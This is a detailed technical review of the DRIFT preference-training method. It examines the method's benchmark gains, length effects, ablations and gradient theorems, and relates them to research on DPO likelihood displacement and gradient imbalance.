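In Wang and colleagues' 14B table, IterDPO's second round with 4,000 complaints reaches a length-controlled score of 47.28, higher than DRIFT's best of 45.42 in that setting. This contradicts their claim that DRIFT outperforms both rivals on all metrics in both settings.

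### What the headline percentages measure

The abstract of the DRIFT paper reports gains of up to 6.23% (7B) and 7.61% (14B) on WildBench, and up to 8.95% (7B) and 12.29% (14B) on AlpacaEval 2. The WildBench figures are relative gains, while the AlpacaEval 2 figures are in percentage points. The 7B model's WildBench score rose by 3.03 points, from 48.66 to 51.69, which is a relative gain of 6.23%. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 8.95 percentage points, from 37.69% to 46.64%, which is a relative gain of about 24%.

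A relative gain on WildBench also means little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The judging model grades each answer from 1 to 10, and Lin and colleagues then subtract 5 and double the result, so a borderline answer scores zero. The published scores appear to be ten times the result of this calculation. A rise from 48.66 to 51.69 therefore corresponds to a rise in the average grade from about 7.43 to 7.58, or 2%.

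WildBench also gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The 7B model's rating rose from 1194.67 to 1199.09. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a lead of that size is expected to win 50.6% of direct comparisons.

The abstract claims that 14B models trained with DRIFT surpass GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. This is true of the overall score, where the model trained on complaints scored 58.30 and GPT-4o-mini scored 57.14. Their Elo ratings are practically equal (1217.61 and 1217.35), and GPT-4o-mini is ahead on creative writing and coding. Before DRIFT training, Qwen2.5-14B was only two points behind GPT-4o-mini.

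### Longer answers

The 14B model's answers on WildBench grew from an average of 3,683 characters to 4,493 after two rounds of training on all the complaints. After two rounds on 4,000 complaints, they averaged 5,333. The 7B model's answers grew from 4,275 to 4,707, and most of that increase came from the warm start.

Answer length alone can greatly change a model's AlpacaEval win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices with separate terms for the tested model's quality, the task's difficulty and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally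 long. With the correction, the two win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

The length-controlled columns therefore deserve more weight than the plain ones. In DRIFT's first round on all the complaints (warm start included), the 14B model's plain win rate rose by 12 points and its length-controlled win rate rose by 3.9 points.

The WildBench score has no such correction, because Lin and colleagues discount length only in their pairwise measure. But length can't explain DRIFT's lead over IterDPO on WildBench. At 14B, the model trained with a second round of IterDPO on 4,000 complaints gave answers of 4,491 characters, almost exactly as long as those from the model trained with DRIFT on 11,000 complaints. DRIFT scored 58.30 and IterDPO 56.63. At 7B the lengths are again nearly equal, and DRIFT leads by 2.75 points. It is harder to tell how much of DRIFT's gain over the untrained model comes from length.

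### More rounds, another model family and safety

Wang and colleagues extended the 7B run to five rounds. DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.47 in round 4 and fell to 51.22 in round 5. SPIN and IterDPO scored below the untrained model in round 1 and declined from there.

DRIFT thus held its gain for longer than its rivals, but it improved little after round 2. Its peak is 0.78 points above its round 2 score, and its round 5 score is slightly below it. The results have no error margins, and scores in these tables often rise or fall by about a point between neighbouring rounds, so the later rounds may have added nothing.

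They also tried Gemma-3-12B-it, a Google model with a higher starting score.

| Gemma-3-12B-it on WildBench | Overall | Information seeking | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.77 | 65.21 | 59.62 |
| SPIN | 59.06 → 51.86 | 63.96 → 59.60 | 58.30 → 50.33 |
| IterDPO | 60.10 → 48.98 | 61.29 → 47.61 | 62.10 → 52.23 |
| DRIFT | 61.73 → 60.88 | 64.71 → 62.82 | 61.23 → 61.33 |

DRIFT's gain was about one point after the first round and a tenth of a point after the second. So for Gemma, DRIFT's advantage is mainly that it didn't damage the model as the rival methods did. IterDPO's first round did better on coding, although Wang and colleagues state that DRIFT was ahead in every category.

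Safety scores changed little. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks was 0.01 before DRIFT training, 0.02 after the first round and 0.01 after the second. The table labels these as percentages, but AdvBench has only about 520 requests, so they are more likely fractions (1% or 2%). Scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic statements about social groups, stayed between 1.54 and 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5.

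That is reassuring, because DRIFT does not remove complaints about proper refusals, which did so much damage in WildReward. These complaints may do less harm in DRIFT because the chosen answer comes from a model that has already had safety training and would often refuse too.

### Why SPIN made the models worse

SPIN's failure matters for identifying the cause because its pairs are roughly the reverse of DRIFT's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of satisfied answers went stale, and they give a theorem showing how SPIN's gradient can fade. The tables suggest a simpler reason, that the logged answers were worse than what Qwen could already write.

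About 76% of WildChat's conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest were with GPT-4, according to Zhao and colleagues. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is at the bottom of the DRIFT paper's WildBench table, where it scored 30.02 with answers of 1,844 characters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.66 before further training, and its answers were more than twice as long. Training with SPIN lowered Qwen's score to 37.86 and shortened its answers to 2,839 characters, bringing both closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

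*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It analyses DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers from the current policy, as in SPIN. When β is small, the gradient is approximately that of plain imitation of the chosen answers, plus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The paper tests this prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with high-quality chosen answers from UltraFeedback. Imitation gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with fresh rejected answers gave 37.6%.

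If SPIN is close to imitation, its results depend on which model wrote the answers it imitates, and here that was mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo. Imitating GPT's logged answers also hurt Qwen3-4B in the SDPO experiments. The decline under SPIN is therefore weak evidence that complaints are better training material than praise, since it would probably have happened with any set of answers from a weaker model.

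### Whether the complaints cause the gain

DRIFT's rejected answers differ from the model's own in two ways. A user complained about them, and another model, usually weaker, wrote them. Either difference could explain the benefit.

The results on UltraFeedback are directly relevant here because GPT-4's grades, rather than users, determined which answers were rejected. DRIFT again pairs those rejected answers with fresh ones. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model after rounds 1 and 2.

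| Model and measure | WildFeedback, 11,000 complaints | UltraFeedback, no complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, WildBench | +1.95, +3.03 | +2.25, +1.66 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +0.59, +2.99 | +0.64, −2.64 |
| 14B, WildBench | +2.19, +3.22 | +3.44, +4.19 |
| 14B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +3.88, +1.35 | +4.88, +3.85 |

The 14B model gained more from training without complaints than with them, on both measures and in both rounds. The 7.61% and 12.29% in the paper's abstract both come from UltraFeedback, the dataset without complaints. The 7B model did better with complaints by round 2, which is the best evidence for using them. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, and WildFeedback's are much more similar to WildBench's.

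Both datasets come from WildChat, so that resemblance is a general worry about the WildBench results. The public log leaves out the test conversations, but some people may appear in both datasets because Lin and colleagues took only the last conversation from each device. But the overlap can't be the main source of DRIFT's gain, because the 14B model trained on UltraFeedback has the highest Qwen score in the paper, 59.27.

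Wang and colleagues describe the warm start as part of their general recipe but don't say whether the UltraFeedback models had it. If they did, those models were also trained on 491 real complaints. That would complicate the AlpacaEval comparison, but the warm start lowered the 14B model's WildBench score by 0.15, so it could hardly explain a gain of 4.19.

In a further experiment, the 7B model wrote its chosen answers from the original request alone, without the user's complaint or the instruction to improve.

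| 7B, 11,000 complaints | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, complaint shown | 50.61 → 51.69 | 43.90 → 46.64 |
| DRIFT, complaint hidden | 50.77 → 51.04 | 46.77 → 45.47 |
| IterDPO, complaint shown | 46.31 → 46.17 | 40.36 → 35.76 |
| IterDPO, complaint hidden | 49.44 → 49.66 | 40.30 → 41.24 |

DRIFT did about as well with the complaint hidden as with it shown, so what users wrote contributed little or nothing. IterDPO did better when the complaint was hidden, though it is unclear how it then selected the chosen answer from each pair. If the selection was random, the pairs contained no information about which answer was better, and IterDPO's scores should have stayed near the warm start's 49.11. They did stay near that score.

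Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from pairing off-policy answers that users disliked with fresh answers from the current model. The experiment supports the part about fresh answers. It doesn't test whether the users' dislike matters, because users had complained about every rejected answer.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran an experiment very close to unguided DRIFT, but without users. They took 50,000 prompts and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs, as SPIN in effect does here, lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it shows that a model can improve on its own answers just by learning to avoid a weaker model's.

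They attribute this to DPO learning from the difference between two answers, which can push a model further than either one. In a deliberately artificial test, a model that normally used about 6 bold headings per answer wrote 81 after training on pairs in which the chosen answer had 3 and the rejected one had 2. The same effect could explain the changes in length under DRIFT and SPIN. Qwen's answers are longer than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so preferring Qwen's rewards length, while preferring the logged GPT-3.5 Turbo answers rewards brevity.

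Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers predicted the benefit of training well, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Wider gaps gave no further benefit. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and Qwen2.5's better ones is probably wider than that.

Pan and colleagues give a formula that shows what would have to be true for the complaints to matter. With unlimited training, DPO would reach the policy

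π_final(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ( p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x) )^(1/β)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that answer y appears as the chosen and as the rejected one. A single pass of training stops well short of this, but the direction is the same. In unguided DRIFT, p⁺ is the model's own distribution, so everything the model learns from outside is in p⁻. For a given set of prompts, the complaints can make a difference only if the answers people complained about differ from those ChatGPT would otherwise have given. If users mostly complained about typical ChatGPT answers, p⁻ would be nearly the same without them.

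Answers that draw real complaints are probably somewhat worse than average, but Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may improve training only slightly. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and replaced the rejected ones with worse ones, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Training a model to prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's does not reliably improve it either. In Geng and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model got worse when trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that DeltaQwen, a Qwen-based pairing, seemed sufficient for DPO on common tasks but did much worse with the training methods IPO and SimPO, although Geng and colleagues had reported success with SimPO. Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT almost entirely with DPO.

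### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The evidence so far can be sorted by who wrote the rejected answer and whether a user had complained about it.

| | A user complained | No user complained |
|---|---|---|
| **Another model wrote the rejected answer** | DRIFT on WildFeedback | DRIFT on UltraFeedback; Geng and colleagues |
| **The model in training wrote it** | Not tested | IterDPO on UltraFeedback |

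These experiments used different prompts, so their results can't be compared cleanly. A proper test would take DRIFT's complaint prompts, have Qwen write the chosen answers from the request alone, and change only the rejected answers. One group of models would train against the logged answers that drew complaints. Another would train against new answers to the same prompts from the same version of ChatGPT, matched for length. If that version is no longer available, an open model of similar strength could write the new answers, with a check that its style is close to ChatGPT's.

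If both groups improved equally, developers would not need complaints to choose the rejected answers and could generate any number of them from an old model. If the first group did better, the difference would measure how much the users' complaints had helped. An easier version, which needs no new answers, would train a model to avoid logged answers that users had praised, using the original prompts. If that model improved just as much, users' dislike could not be the cause of the improvement.

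The difference may be only about a point, judging by Pan and colleagues' results, while the 14B model's length-controlled score changed by 2.5 points between two rounds of DRIFT. Each version would therefore need several training runs, with length controlled and preferably with some human judges.

The untested cell of the table matters most to a company that runs its own chatbot. Its users complain about answers from its current model, or one slightly older, and those answers are about as good as the fresh ones DRIFT would pair with them, without the wide gap between Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. To test this, researchers would have to deploy Qwen2.5 to real users, collect the answers that drew complaints, and train it on those alongside a matched set of its answers that drew none.

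## Mathematical arguments about fading gradients

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why DRIFT held its gains longer than SPIN and IterDPO. DRIFT's pairs, they argue, keep producing useful updates, while SPIN's updates fade away. The average DPO update is

g = β E[ σ(−s) d ], where d = ∇_θ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y⁻|x)

Here σ(−s) is a pair's weight, and d is the direction in which the pair pushes the policy.

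### Three ways for an update to fade

Imagine a model with a single adjustable parameter, so that d is just a number, and set β to 0.1.

| Situation | Weight σ(−s) | d | Average size of one pair's update | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy start | 0.5 | +4 for every pair | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pairs already separated (s = 5) | 0.007 | +4 for every pair | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Answers nearly alike | 0.5 | +0.1 for every pair | 0.005 | 0.005 |
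| Pairs disagree | 0.5 | +4 for half, −4 for half | 0.2 | 0 |

Gradients that fade because the model already separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones are harmless if the preference labels were correct. When the two answers in a pair are alike, the model may still rank them no better than chance, but this matters little because the answers barely differ. Disagreement between pairs is the hardest of the three causes to notice because the updates cancel out without shrinking individually. A developer who logged the size of each pair's update would see 0.2 throughout, even though the model was not changing.

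The best evidence about answers becoming alike comes from self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them itself and trains with DPO on the best against the worst. A different team from DRIFT's, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of this. The gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more similar. For an idealised model in which a representation h determines each answer, the team proves that

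‖d‖ ≤ C ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. As the two representations converge, d shrinks with them, provided that C stays bounded. C differs from pair to pair, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect and leaves its size open.

Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the original model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. It takes the chosen answer from a temporary model trained one step ahead, if that answer scores higher. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same compute. DRIFT also takes its rejected answers from an older model, so this result supports that part of its design, but not its use of complaints, because no user had complained about any of the answers. Some of the gain may also come from the improvement in the chosen answers.

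### Lemma 1: the size of single updates

Wang and colleagues start their case for DRIFT with a lower bound. Consider the pairs whose weight σ(−s) is at least τ, a number between 0 and 0.5. If these make up at least a share p₀ of all pairs, and their d has an average length of at least Δ, then

E‖∇_θ ℓ‖ ≥ β τ p₀ Δ

For example, suppose 40% of pairs have a weight of at least 0.25, which means a margin of at most 1.1, and d has an average length of 10 for these pairs. If β is 0.1, the average length of the gradients of single pairs is at least 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.1.

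The lemma is correct, and its proof takes one line. But it bounds the average length of the separate gradients, whereas training follows g, their average. The lemma's conditions rule out a case where every pair is separated or every pair's answers are alike, but they still allow the gradients to cancel. This happens in the last row of the table, where the average length is 0.2 and g is zero.

The lemma is not specific to DRIFT either. At the start of any DPO training, s is zero and every weight is 0.5, so the lemma's conditions hold for any dataset whose paired answers differ enough to give different gradients. Evidence that the conditions hold for longer with DRIFT would set it apart, but the lemma assumes this without proving it.

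DRIFT's design could even speed up separation. ChatGPT wrote the rejected answers and Qwen the chosen ones, which stops the two from becoming alike but also lets the policy separate most pairs by learning a difference of style, such as writing longer answers.

### Does DRIFT renew its reference model?

Separation builds up across rounds only if the reference model stays the same. Suppose the margin s on a typical pair is 2 by the end of round 1, so the weight is 0.12. If round 2 keeps the original reference, it begins with a similar weight for similar pairs. If the newly trained model becomes the reference, s returns to zero and every weight returns to 0.5.

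The printed DRIFT algorithm takes one reference model as input and never updates it, which suggests that the reference stays fixed. The appendix suggests otherwise, since it states that only the training data and the starting model change between rounds. The instructions in Wang and colleagues' published code tell users to generate new answers with the latest model and then train with a standard toolkit, but they don't mention the reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation says that if the user supplies no reference, the software creates one to match the model it is about to train. A sample Hugging Face script also loads both from the same place. DRIFT therefore probably renews its reference each round, unless one of its configuration files names a different one.

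If so, separation can't explain why the three methods diverge over several rounds, because SPIN and IterDPO used the same training recipe and would have had the same reset. Renewal also loosens the tie to the original model, because the DPO penalty then limits how far the policy moves within each round but not over five rounds.

### Theorem 1: does an update make the answers better?

A large update doesn't necessarily improve the model, so Wang and colleagues also try to prove that DRIFT's updates do. They write J(θ) for the average true quality of the policy's answers, measured by an unknown reward r* between 0 and 1. They define an "improvement event" as the set of pairs whose weight is at least τ and whose chosen answer is truly better than the rejected one by at least a fixed amount.

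The theorem needs three assumptions. At least a share p_imp of pairs belongs to the improvement event. Within the event, the alignment a = ⟨∇J, d⟩ averages at least λ, where λ is positive. (The alignment of a pair is positive if a small step along d raises quality, and negative if it lowers quality.) And J is smooth, which means that its slope changes no faster than a constant L_J allows. The claimed result, for a step of size η, is

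J(θ + ηg) ≥ J(θ) + η β τ p_imp λ − (L_J / 2) η² ‖g‖²

The last term shrinks with the square of η, so a small enough step should always improve the answers.

The proof has a gap. To a first approximation, a step changes J by η β E[σ(−s) a], where the average covers all the pairs. The proof keeps only the pairs in the improvement event and drops the others. This is valid if the others contribute zero or more, but they can pull the other way. Take a dataset in which half the pairs are good and half are bad:

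| Half of the pairs | Weight | Alignment | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer is better | 0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| The chosen answer is worse | 0.9 | −1 | −0.45 |
| All pairs | | | −0.20 |

Every assumption of the theorem holds here, with τ = 0.5, p_imp = 0.5 and λ = 1. Under the theorem, the gain should be at least 0.25β per unit of step size. The actual gain is −0.20β, so a small step makes the model worse.

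The weights in this example are plausible, because a weight of 0.9 means that s is about −2.2, which can happen with a mislabelled pair. The theorem would still fail with equal weights of 0.5, because the contributions would then add up to zero instead of 0.25.

A pair in DRIFT is bad when the fresh answer is worse than the logged one. This is most likely when the complaint was mistaken and the logged answer was good. It can also happen after a justified complaint, if the policy makes a worse mistake. About 17% of GPT-4's complaint labels in WildFeedback are wrong, but many of the resulting pairs are probably still good, since Qwen2.5 usually writes better answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

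A small share of bad pairs can do a lot of harm late in a round. Suppose good pairs have reached a margin of 2 and bad pairs have fallen to −2, with alignments of equal size. Each good pair then has a weight of 0.12 and each bad pair a weight of 0.88, so bad pairs cancel the effect of all the good ones once they make up 12% of the data.

The proof also has a smaller gap inside the improvement event. The theorem assumes only that alignment is positive on average there, and the weights may be larger for pairs where it is negative. Suppose half the pairs in the event have an alignment of +3 and a weight of 0.5, and the rest have an alignment of −1 and a weight of 0.9. The average alignment is 1, so by the proof's reasoning the weighted average should be at least 0.5, but it is actually 0.3.

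Both gaps close if we assume that the weighted alignment over all pairs, E[σ(−s) a], is at least some positive number κ. The gain per unit of step is then at least βκ. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, that the average update points towards better answers. A more informative repair would assume that no pair inside the event has negative alignment, and that negative alignments outside it lower the average by at most B. The guaranteed gain becomes β(τ p_imp λ − B), which is positive only if B is less than τ p_imp λ. Human judges could estimate B roughly by comparing a few hundred of DRIFT's fresh answers with the logged ones.

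Even if it were repaired, the theorem would apply to any DPO method whose pairs are mostly right, including IterDPO. It also implies nothing about variety, because a policy that always gave the same excellent answer to a prompt could maximize J.

### Proposition 1: what happens to SPIN

SPIN trains the model to prefer logged answers that satisfied users to its own. Wang and colleagues ask what happens if it succeeds completely, so that the policy gives each satisfied answer exactly as often as it occurs in the data. At this fixed point, the chosen and rejected answers are two independent draws from the same distribution. "A chosen, B rejected" is then as likely as "B chosen, A rejected", and d averages zero. Only differences in weight between pairs can leave anything over. The proposition limits this remainder:

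‖g‖ ≤ (β/4) √Var(s) √E‖d‖², with Var(s) = 2β² Var(h(y)) and h(y) = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Var is the variance, and 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic function. If h varies little among the satisfied answers, g is small.

If β is 0.1, h has a variance of 1, and d has a length of about 10 for nearly every pair, the average update has a length of at most 0.035. But SPIN also meets the conditions of Lemma 1 at this same point. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of s, so at least half the pairs have a margin of zero or below and a weight of at least 0.5. By the lemma, the average length of single-pair gradients is then at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25.

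The paper therefore compares a different quantity for each method. It credits DRIFT with large gradients on single pairs, which SPIN can also have, and criticizes SPIN for a small average gradient without proving that DRIFT's average is large.

Both quantities vanish for SPIN in one case. If the data contain only one satisfied answer to a prompt, as chat logs normally do, the chosen and rejected answers are identical at the fixed point. But to reach that point, the policy would have to reproduce the logged answer word for word, and one pass over the data per round is unlikely to bring it close.

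The average gradient falls to zero in any training method that reaches its goal. SPIN's stopping point would be a success if the satisfied answers were excellent. But in the DRIFT experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo had written most of them, and Qwen2.5 could already write better ones.

The timing of SPIN's losses also counts against fading as their cause. Its WildBench score fell steeply in the first round, when the updates had the least time to fade. In one of Yidong Wang and colleagues' comparisons, SPIN lowered a model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.73 to 5.63 in the first round, before it rose to 7.09 in the second.

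### Imitation has an end point and avoidance does not

A simple identity gives a better account of why DRIFT's updates persist. If answers come from the policy itself, the gradient of their log-probability averages zero:

E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ] = 0 for y drawn from π_θ

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so no change of parameters can raise them all. At the start of a round with a renewed reference, every weight is 0.5, so the policy's own answers drop out of the average update.

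- In SPIN, the policy writes the rejected answers, which leaves g = (β/2) E[∇_θ log π_θ(y⁺|x)]. The update imitates the answers that satisfied users.
- In DRIFT without the complaint in view, the policy writes the chosen answers, which leaves g = −(β/2) E[∇_θ log π_θ(y⁻|x)]. The update avoids the answers that drew complaints.

Imitation ends when the policy matches the data, but avoidance has no comparable end because the policy can always make a bad answer less likely, even one it would never write. In the example of the tenant with the landlord's email, DRIFT would keep making ChatGPT's two paragraphs less likely long after the model had switched to bullet points.

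DRIFT's gradient may well persist, as Wang and colleagues claim, but persistence alone doesn't show that the updates are useful. Within a round, σ(−s) gradually weakens the updates, and renewing the reference strengthens them again. The main limits on DRIFT are therefore its small learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) and its single pass over the data per round.

When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the other answers together gain what it loses. Suppose a policy gives answer A a probability of 0.5, answer B 0.3 and the rejected answer 0.2. In a model that stores one adjustable score per answer, the average update raises A's score by 0.5 units, raises B's by 0.3 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.8. After a step of that size, the probabilities are about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Nearly all the freed probability has gone to A, which was already the most likely answer. *Reinforcement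 Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on this "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer except the one the model is most confident in.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answers. Suppose a policy gives two answers a probability of 0.10 each, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The margin rises from 0 to 0.16 and the loss falls, although the policy now gives the chosen answer half as often. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

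They showed that DPO can catastrophically lower the probability of the preferred answer, even in a very simple setting. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely.

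The cause is how a model represents words. It scores each possible next word by multiplying that word's vector with its current internal state. In an invented example where the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for mildness, "Yes" is (2, 1), "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, −1). Training moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 2). The score of "Yes" then changes by 4, that of "No" by 0 and that of "Never" by −5. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the subtraction cancels most of it, and the resulting direction favours "Yes".

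For whole answers, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. Pairs with high CHES scores contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and another dataset. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, displacement instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing those pairs prevented the drop.

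This is a stronger argument for DRIFT's pairing than the paper's own theorems. IterDPO takes both answers from one model, which probably represents them more similarly than it would an answer from Qwen and one from ChatGPT. Displacement could then explain part of IterDPO's decline. But nobody has computed CHES scores for these pairs, and the score depends on length as well as meaning. The same risk applies to methods like RLHI, in which a model makes small revisions to its own answers.

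Displacement matters most on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. DRIFT's WildBench scores for maths rose, which is evidence against severe displacement in that area.

Some displacement is unavoidable. *From r to Q* (2024) considers the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. If the chosen answers are typical of the reference model, then

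E[ β log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) ] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) ≤ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Any change in the policy makes the reference model's own answers less likely on average. DRIFT without the complaint in view fits this case exactly if it renews the reference and samples without favouring likely words, since the chosen answers then come straight from the reference model.

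In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that displacement can even be a good sign. They attribute displacement to preferences that carry many kinds of information, such as tone, layout and completeness. Learning these preferences spreads probability over more answers. In their experiments, such preferences seemed important for following general instructions, while narrower ones helped with factual questions. Complaints like the tenant's mostly concern instructions, so a modest fall in the chosen answer's probability is not alarming by itself.

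### What DRIFT's training curves show

Wang and colleagues publish training curves for DRIFT's two rounds on the 14B model. In both rounds, the average reward rises for the chosen answers and falls for the rejected ones. The "reward" here is β times the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The chosen answers therefore became more likely on average, so these runs show no overall displacement.

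This appears to conflict with the inequality above. The most likely explanation is that, in the main DRIFT runs, the model wrote the chosen answers with the complaint in view. Such answers aren't typical of what the reference model writes from the request alone, so their probability can rise. Less random sampling or an older reference model would have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, the curves may not hold for the version of DRIFT that hides the complaint.

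The curves don't cover the 7B model or its later rounds. They also include no runs of SPIN or IterDPO, so they can't show that DRIFT avoids a problem those methods have. And they don't measure the size of the average update. A growing gap between the two rewards means σ(−s) is falling, so if anything the curves show ordinary fading within each round.

### DPO's unequal pull on the two answers

Several papers trace DPO's problems to an imbalance between its effects on chosen and rejected answers. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, write x₁ for the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss of one pair becomes

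ℓ = −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) )

and its sensitivity to x₁, divided by its sensitivity to x₂, is x₂/x₁. If x₁ has risen to 1.2 and x₂ has fallen to 0.3, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than it teaches it to write good ones.

*AdaDPO* (2026) gives a similar example with plain probabilities. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the loss is five times as sensitive to the rejected one. The paper also distinguishes this imbalance in how fast the two probabilities change from displacement, which is a fall in the chosen answer's probability.

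These ratios exaggerate the problem, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A change in the parameters moves an answer's probability by an amount proportional to that probability. A factor of one-fifth in the model therefore cancels the factor of five in the loss. In the formula for g, both answers have the same weight, βσ(−s).

The two gradients inside d can still differ in length, which would create a real imbalance. Each gradient pushes a word's own score by 1 minus the word's probability, so the push is 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9 and 0.9 for a word with a probability of 0.1. DRIFT's rejected answers come from another model and probably contain more words to which Qwen gives a low probability, so their gradients should be longer than those of the fresh answers.

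*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations. It compares DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, when the training answers were drawn evenly from the whole range, DPO's largest updates could fall far from both the model's usual answers and the best ones. When the answers came from the model itself, DPO and PPO behaved similarly. DRIFT falls between these two cases because every pair has one answer of each kind. The analysis assumes that an update for one answer hardly affects any other, which is unrealistic for answers that share most of their words.

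### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change the data. Razin and colleagues filter out the pairs whose two answers are most similar, which preserved refusals better than adding an imitation term did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and uses a curriculum that accounts for their difficulty. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, this method, MixDPO, did better than two changes to the loss. One was DPOP, which penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability below its reference level, and the other added plain imitation of the chosen answer.

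The DRIFT team also seems to have tried an imitation term. Their full WildBench table includes a 7B run labelled "RPO", Hugging Face's name for DPO with such a term. It scored 50.42 after two rounds, compared with 51.69 for ordinary DRIFT. One run is weak evidence, but the lack of benefit makes sense because, when the chosen answers are the policy's own, imitating them contributes almost nothing to the average update at the start of a round.

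Other methods rebalance how strongly the update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. Ma and colleagues' Balanced-DPO reweights the gradients. *BPO* (2025) concentrates on the chosen answer whenever its probability gain falls too far behind the rejected answer's drop. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected answer, which lets the chosen answer's probability recover, though in some runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model the rejected answer became more likely too. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the displacement comes from a few words whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that limits those drops.

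Rebalancing may not suit DRIFT. When the complaint is hidden, the policy learns almost entirely from the rejected answers at the start of a round, so reducing their influence would weaken that learning as well as the side effects.

A deeper change is to replace the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies penalties built from a function f of the ratio t of an answer's new probability to its old one. To resist displacement, f must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above. DPO's usual penalty, f(t) = t log t, fails this condition because its lowest point is at about t = 0.37. The paper proves that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient, although its proposed loss, SquaredPO, did reduce displacement in tests.

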